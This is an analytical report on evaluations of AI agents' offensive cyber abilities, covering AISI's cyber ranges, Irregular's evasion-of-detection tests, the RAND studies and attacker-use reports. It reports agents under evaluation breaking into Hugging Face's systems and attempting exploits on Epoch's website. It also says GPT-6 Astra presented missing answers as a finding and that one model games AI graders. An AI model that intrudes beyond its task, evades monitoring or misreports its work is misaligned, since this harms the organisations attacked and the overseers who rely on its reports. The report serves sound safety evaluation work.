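| AISI's calculation from METR's results, spring 2026 | Software | 80% | 4.2 months | 7-fold |
| METR, November 2026 | Largely software | 50% | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

The independent estimate is close to AISI's February figure, but it is rough. The researcher ran each model once per task, allowed at most 25 tool calls on the harder puzzles, and estimated most of the human times with help from a language model. The tasks were public, so solutions were probably in some models' training data.

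It also gave much shorter horizons than METR's software tasks did. The best models of mid-2025 had a 50% horizon of six minutes, about a tenth of METR's figure. The only real human times came from the first team to solve each puzzle in a competition, and comparing a model with the fastest team shortens its horizon, so the gap doesn't show that models were ten times worse at security. The growth rate is more trustworthy than the level, because a bias that changes every model's horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the doubling time.

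METR's doubling time for software tasks, 3.6 months, is the shortest in the table. But it includes models from the second half of 2026, while AISI's 4.7 months for security tasks predates even Mythos Preview. The difference therefore doesn't show that software skills are improving faster than security skills.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI also tests whole attacks on cyber ranges. Until spring 2026 it had two ranges, which was too few to estimate a time horizon. "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, and AISI estimates a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. The agent starts with access to the network, follows a route AISI planted, and meets no defenders or security tools.

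In April 2026 AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts, according to gentic.news. AISI then tested a newer version, which succeeded in 6 of 10. The newer version was also the first model to complete the other range, "Cooling Tower", succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

AISI takes this as a sign that abilities can jump between versions of one model, without a new release. The completion of Cooling Tower supports this view. The change from three successes to six is weaker evidence, because two equally good agents would differ by at least that much in about a quarter of such comparisons.

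GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview also had similar scores on AISI's expert-level single tasks, at 71.4% and 68.6%, while GPT-5.4 had scored 52.4%. So the first two models to complete a range also did much better than GPT-5.4 on short tasks.

### Zero Energy

AISI meant the next range, Zero Energy, to last. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months building and securing the range, with help from the security firm SpecterOps and a design review by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Nobody planted a route into it. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), its purpose is to test whether a model can discover a way through by itself.

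Three OpenAI models attempted the task, each with only a stated goal and no human help. Two solved it the first time AISI used it.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | None | 11 of 11 completed | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | – | $429 | $168 |

A fault in AISI's infrastructure cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some news coverage compared that time with the five months that experts had spent building the range, not attacking it. Nobody has published a time for human attackers on Zero Energy.

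With so few runs, the success rates are less certain than they look. An agent with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all 12 runs about 5% of the time. The difference between the Astra models and GPT-5.6 Sol is far too large to be due to chance, though AISI notes that the older model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

A range can also make a steady improvement look sudden, because a moderate gain at each stage of an attack can greatly increase the share of attacks completed. Suppose an attack has 30 stages and one failure ends it. An agent that gets each stage right 85% of the time would complete fewer than 1% of attacks, while one that gets each right 99.5% of the time would complete 86%.

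AISI switched off the models' security safeguards for these tests. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) warns that the results therefore don't reflect how the models perform in public use. Switching off the safeguards helps in measuring ability, because a refusal would otherwise look the same as a failure.

Other conditions made the task easier than an attack on a real company. Automatic security software was running, but no person or AI system responded to its alerts. Some standard protections were off because they didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates issued since September 2026 (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). The network was also small and had no real users.

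The most important flaw was a set-up mistake that let the agents reach internal systems from the start. They still had no login details, but AISI treats them as attackers who already had a foothold, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The runs therefore show that the agents could take control once they were partly inside, but not how often they would have got in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

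The agents had no internet access, so they couldn't look anything up, and a small network without cloud services offers fewer ways in. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", since a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human helper could all improve them. That is reasonable for this simulated network, but the same agents could do worse on a defended one, because none of the runs tested whether they could avoid being caught.

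### Single tasks and whole scenarios

In September 2026, Irregular, a commercial evaluator, worked with OpenAI to compare two of the same models, GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports average success rates on 22 short single tasks in three areas and on ten longer scenarios that each require a whole attack.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
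| Single tasks: attacks on simulated networks | 94% | 100% |
| Single tasks: finding and exploiting weaknesses | 85% | 100% |
| Single tasks: evading detection | 51% | 52% |
| Scenarios | 27% | 59% |

GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 single tasks and nine of the ten scenarios at least once, so it could do nearly everything in both sets. But it was much less consistent on the scenarios, where it averaged 59%. That average is not comparable with the 20 of 22, because it counts every failed attempt, while a task counts as solved at least once even if most attempts fail.

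The two tasks the model never solved must both involve evasion, since it averaged 100% in the other two areas. Evasion is also the only skill that barely changed between the models. Zero Energy tested evasion only lightly because nobody was watching for the attacker, whereas Irregular's scenarios include monitoring tools that react to the agent's actions.

Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, which describes the scenarios, explains why a model that is good at single tasks may fail at a whole attack. The model has to order the tasks correctly, choose between branches, and recover from errors that its own actions caused. Irregular concludes that single-task tests underestimate the risk from a model, but a test that misses these failures would overestimate it.

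Accumulated errors could account for much of GPT-5.6 Sol's low score. By the horizon formula, an agent that gets each stage right 94% of the time would complete 27% of scenarios with about 21 stages. At 85% per stage, it would complete 27% of scenarios with eight stages. The single tasks aren't the stages of the scenarios, so this shows only that the two sets of scores are compatible.

The same explanation doesn't work for GPT-6 Astra. It scored perfectly on attacking networks and exploiting weaknesses, so it should have completed nearly every scenario that needed only those skills. Its remaining failures may come from evasion, from trouble linking the stages, or from stages harder than any of the single tasks. Evasion hardly improved, so it can't explain the improvement from 27% to 59%.

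In a third set of tests, called FrontierCyber, Irregular gave the models real, current software and devices with no planted weaknesses. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the highest of the four difficulty levels. The levels are unreliable because they are based on predictions. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the challenges labelled hard but only 30% of those labelled medium.

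Irregular's results call for some caution because it has a commercial relationship with developers and outsiders can't inspect its scenarios. It has good reason to keep them private, since it builds each one from scratch, modeled on a real incident, so that models can't have seen the solution in training. AISI's independent results point in the same direction, with GPT-6 Astra far ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on long attacks.

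### The lag of open-weight models

All of these leading models are closed, meaning people can use them only through the developer. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and remove its safeguards. The best open-weight models trail the closed ones, and AISI measures the lag by finding which older closed model each open-weight model matches.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that leading open-weight models lag the frontier on cyber tasks by four to seven months, down from a lag of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The lag depends on the kind of test.

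| | On 70 single tasks | On The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Matched Claude Opus 4.6, four months older | Matched Claude Opus 4.5, almost seven months older |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Matched Claude Opus 4.5, five months older | Did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, seven months older |

On The Last Ones, DeepSeek V4-Pro was therefore more than seven months behind, so the published range of four to seven months fits GLM-5.2 better than it fits the two models together. AISI thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to maximize their performance.

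陈 (2026) reports in *OpenAI五小时攻破最难“黑客考题”*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that in December 2026 the NCSC cited AISI's figure of four to six months for the lag of open models. The NCSC expects that in 2027 open models will have abilities like those of the Astra models. If the lag stays between four and seven months, an open model would match GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November 2026, between March and June 2027. However, AISI says that its measurements don't predict whether open models will repeat the jump that began with Mythos Preview.

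The same lag in months also leaves a model further behind when the leading models improve faster. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, a model four to seven months behind can handle tasks about 36% to 55% as long as the leader can. With METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, the range would be about 26% to 46%.

### Better execution or new knowledge

None of these measurements holds knowledge constant. A newer model has usually been trained on more text about security, and it has also had more practice at carrying out tasks, so a higher score could reflect either. AISI acknowledges this about its ranges, where the record of a stalled agent doesn't show whether it lacked the security skill for the next step or the ability to keep following a long plan.

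Repeated attempts by one model give some indication of whether missing knowledge causes its failures, because its training is the same every time. GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 59% across ten scenarios. It failed every attempt at one scenario, so it succeeded in about 66% of its attempts at the other nine. Missing knowledge is an unlikely cause of its failures on those nine, because it completed the same attacks in other attempts. Some of the successes may have depended on a lucky discovery, however. Mythos Preview's four failures on The Last Ones are similar.

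Irregular doesn't say how many scenarios GPT-5.6 Sol solved at least once, so the same arithmetic can't show how much of GPT-6 Astra's improvement over it came from greater consistency. GPT-5.6 Sol's average of 27% could mean that it solved three scenarios about 90% of the time, or nine scenarios 30% of the time. The improvement would come mainly from completing new scenarios in the first case, and mainly from completing the same scenarios more reliably in the second.

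GLM-5.2, an open model, and Claude Opus 4.6 performed about equally on AISI's single tasks at all four levels of difficulty, so they probably have similar security skills. They also kept pace for the first 11 steps of The Last Ones, but then GLM-5.2 stalled while Claude Opus 4.6 went further. This looks like a difference in execution, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model, shows the same pattern. But a later step may have needed a skill that the single tasks don't cover, and AISI regards its ranges as weaker evidence than its much larger set of single tasks.

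Other results suggest that knowledge matters a lot. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a security benchmark. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, reports that it scored 39.0% on a version rebuilt from vulnerabilities of the previous three months. The model's training data is less likely to have covered these recent vulnerabilities than older ones. But part of the drop may be due to harder problems, since the new version was made because the old one had become too easy.

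Recalled solutions can't explain everything that the newest models do. On FrontierCyber, GPT-6 Astra found several previously unknown weaknesses in widely used software that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed. On Zero Energy, both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. The agents had no planted route to find and no internet to search, so they had to work out part of what they needed to know during the attack. In such runs, an agent gains some of its knowledge by acting well, so a quiz given beforehand would miss much of what it knew by the end.

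## Evidence from real work and real incidents

Almost all the scores so far come from tasks designed as tests, with a clear goal and a fixed way to check the result. Most real work has neither, so an agent that does well on tests may still do badly at a job.

### Epoch AI's staff tasks

Anson Ho is a researcher at Epoch AI, a group that tracks progress in AI. For *How close is AI to taking my job?*, published in February 2026, he gave the best agents of the time three tasks, mostly from his own job. The agents failed all three.

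Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a larger round from October, in which six models attempted 11 tasks. The tasks included designing graphics, writing short research reports, building interactive data tools, researching data centres and planning research. Each model received about as much context as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help. Epoch graded the results by the standards it applies to its staff.

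Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led that round, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The next month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, averaged about 82% and 65%, but none of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

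A model can average 82% and still fail every task, because one serious fault is enough to get the work rejected. By the horizon formula, a model that meets each of ten requirements 82% of the time would meet all ten in 14% of tasks, and one that meets each 65% of the time would do so in about 1%.

The choice of tasks also makes the result look worse. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the set because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and the group now partly automates that step. If Epoch drops each task once a model can do it, the remaining tasks will always be ones that models fail. The November result therefore covers only the work at Epoch that agents can't yet do.

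Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores, so the index did not predict the 17-point difference between them on staff tasks. One possible explanation comes from Mowshowitz (2026), who writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. Such a model could take over the Zero Energy network in every run, a task where success is unmistakable, and still disappoint an editor who wants a clear chart. The explanation is one commentator's impression, and scores from a few attempts at a few tasks are imprecise.

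Results on freelance work are also low but rising quickly. The Remote Labor Index uses real projects in fields such as architecture, animation and web development, and human judges compare each result with a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects when the benchmark came out. Claude Fable 5, an older model than those in Epoch's tests, later reached 15.8%. The later agents also had better scaffolds, so the increase isn't due to the models alone.

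### Unused knowledge and poor judgement

Epoch didn't test what the models knew about each task, so we have to infer from the faults which were failures to act on available knowledge.

In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do. The agent seems not to have used what it knew when it set the budget, since it could almost certainly have explained that a model may run out of tokens before it answers. Misreading the result was a failure of judgement, because the agent attributed the missing answers to the wrong cause, much like the repair agents in SREGym that blamed the first anomaly they saw.

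The models in the November study also tended to rely on their first attempts. They probably failed to use what they knew here too, because any of them could explain why a draft needs checking and revising. They reused existing ideas and struggled to pick out the key findings. These are better described as failures of judgement, because there is no known procedure for telling which idea is original or which result matters most.

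The graphics task is harder to classify. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's style but produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a clean, simple one. The examples contained the information the model needed, but it may not have worked out what they had in common.

Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work. If a model really believes its cluttered chart is better than the designer's, it doesn't know what a better chart looks like, so closing the knowing-doing gap wouldn't improve the chart. The preference may partly reflect a bias towards the model's own style, but it suggests that poor judgement causes much of the shortfall on Epoch's open-ended tasks.

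The models' trouble with research design may have the same cause. Hong and colleagues found that the models could propose promising directions but struggled to turn them into experiments someone could run. A promising direction is only the start of a plan, and the models may not have known how to complete it, even though the result resembles a gap between a plan and its execution.

### The UK government's search of its own code

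Models need less of this kind of judgement to find flaws in software, and they have found many in systems that people depend on. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a 2026 trial across nine UK government organisations. For a month, the Centre ran weekly sessions in which teams worked alongside specialists from AISI and the NCSC, using frontier models to search the government's public code for weaknesses.

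The teams chose their own methods. One had models challenge each other's findings in several stages, and then a person checked every line. Another used ordinary scanning programs to produce leads for the models to investigate. A third turned an audit of hundreds of services into instructions that models could reuse.

Together they made 407 findings, some of them critical weaknesses, and spent £13,000 on tokens. The departments fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

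That is about £32 per finding, but each new and dangerous weakness cost more, because the departments already knew about some of the findings and had other protections against them. The £13,000 also leaves out the time of the people who set up the searches and checked the results. The Centre doesn't say how many of the 407 were new, or how many false alarms people had to reject.

Human work limited the process at both ends. Experts had to break the problem down and supply the wider context, and the best findings relied heavily on them. Agents then flagged possible weaknesses far faster than people could check them. Confirmed weaknesses still had to go through each department's usual process for prioritising, reviewing and releasing fixes. A department that knows about a weakness but hasn't yet fixed it has the kind of knowing-doing gap that Pfeffer and Sutton described in companies.

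The trial is good evidence that models can find weaknesses in real code. It is weak evidence about unaided agents, because people chose the targets, confirmed the important findings and managed the repairs.

The Centre also concludes that the design of the system around a model matters more than the choice of model. This seems to contradict Liu and Han's programming experiments, in which changing the model affected results more than changing the scaffold. The tasks may explain the difference, since a single programming job needs little more than a command line, while a search through many code collections requires dividing up the work and filtering the results. But the case study includes no controlled comparison of models or methods, so it can't settle the question.

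### RAND's trial with people and its re-test with agents

Two studies by RAND, a non-profit research organisation, compare people who received a model's advice with agents that did the work themselves. In the first, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) randomly gave half of 157 participants access to AI chatbots using models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The participants, who included novices and people with technical backgrounds, attempted three complete attacks in a test setting between September 2025 and January 2026.

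Nearly everyone failed the harder attacks, with or without a chatbot. On the easiest attack, access to a chatbot raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical participants, but most of the study's estimates were so uncertain that the true effect could be zero.

Novices benefited most on the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that the chatbots gave them basic skills and the motivation to continue, but did not make them better at every later step. The chatbots supplied knowledge and the novices had to act on it, so the novices' difficulties may partly be a human version of the knowing-doing gap. Refusals were also an obstacle. Half of the participants with AI access had a request refused, and 40% of those had to follow up at least three times.

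RAND researchers Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, using Sonnet and Opus 4.6, in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*. The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Participants in the first study had eight hours.

The re-test's conclusion about novices is an inference, because it had no new participants and the researchers ran the agents themselves. Their prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and they stepped in only when a process hung, so many novices could probably get the same results. But a real novice might fail to install the software or to notice that it had stopped. One agent also built on progress that a different model had left on the target, which saved it time and money, so the reported totals may be lower than with fresh targets.

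The later study also used newer models and had them act for themselves instead of advising a person. Either change could explain the improvement from almost no successes on the harder attacks to a perfect record. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to run the 2025 models as agents or give people the 2026 models as chatbots.

Sperisen and colleagues recommend that security tests now include active defenders who can detect and respond to attacks. Their own targets were passive, so the re-test couldn't show how much a defender would have reduced the agents' success. Irregular's results support the recommendation, since evading detection was the one skill that barely improved between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

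A real incident supports the same conclusion. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* reports that in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that Hugging Face detected them almost at once with the help of its own AI agents. A test that recorded only whether the agents got in would not have shown that they were detected.

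### Reports of attackers using AI

Official accounts of what agents can do for attackers changed during 2026. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review summarised in TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*, judged that fully autonomous attacks remained limited. It described agents that ran irrelevant commands, lost track of the state of an attack and couldn't recover from simple errors without human help. These are largely failures of execution. Newer models have since completed long attacks on undefended test networks, so the judgement no longer holds for that setting.

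By November 2026, the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel, and the NCSC said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

If the attacks rely on known methods, AI is mainly saving attackers labour. We would expect this from agents that can act on knowledge that was already public. But the NCSC describes attackers working with AI tools, and it doesn't separate what the agents did alone from what people did.

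Anthropic, the developer of Claude, studied how attackers use AI and reports that the share of actors it rated as medium or high risk rose from 33% in the first half of the study period to 56% in the second. According to Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks*, Anthropic reviewed 832 accounts, and 67.3% of them used AI to prepare for attacks, for example by developing malware. Attackers used AI more to explore accounts inside networks they had already entered, and less for phishing.

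The risk ratings give the most weight to the more harmful activities, many of which happen inside a network. The increase therefore shows that more of these actors were using AI for advanced work, but not how often that work succeeded. A company can also count only the attackers it identifies, so better detection could change the mix of attackers it counts.

### Failures that nobody reports

An incident proves that something can happen, but to estimate how often agents succeed we also need to know how often they fail. The number of incidents that become public depends on three quantities:

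reported incidents = attempts × success rate × share of successes reported

Very different success rates can produce the same number of reports, as these invented figures show:

| Attempts | Success rate | Share of successes reported | Reported incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40% | 50% | 20 |
| 2,000 | 10% | 10% | 20 |
| 10,000 | 0.4% | 50% | 20 |

Public incidents can make agents look more reliable than they are, because failed attacks may go unreported. Attackers have no reason to publish their failures, and defenders may never notice an attempt that their systems blocked. When defenders do notice one, they often can't tell whether an agent carried it out. Public incidents can also understate the harm, because some successful attacks go undetected.

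The same problem affects trends. When attacks become cheaper, attackers can try more often. If attempts quadruple while the success rate halves, the number of successful attacks still doubles. The rise the NCSC describes is a real problem for the organisations under attack, but it doesn't by itself show that agents have become better at attacking.

The Epoch and RAND studies avoid this problem because the researchers chose the tasks in advance and counted the failures. However, they cover few tasks, and RAND's had no defenders. The UK trial falls somewhere in between because it covered real systems but reported only its findings, not how many searches found nothing.

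Developers of closed models could produce better figures. When an attacker's agent runs on such a model, its commands and their results usually pass through the developer's service, so the developer could count failed attempts as well as successful ones. Developers get no such record when an attacker runs an open-weight model privately, and the NCSC says that some attackers now use cheap open models.

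Targets can also publish what they see. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an incident report about agents that attempted exploits on Epoch's website during another organisation's alignment evaluation. Aguirre and colleagues recommend that AI developers and security analysts build a widely accessible database linking AI misuse to malicious activity. The database would have to include failed attempts for anyone to calculate a success rate from it.
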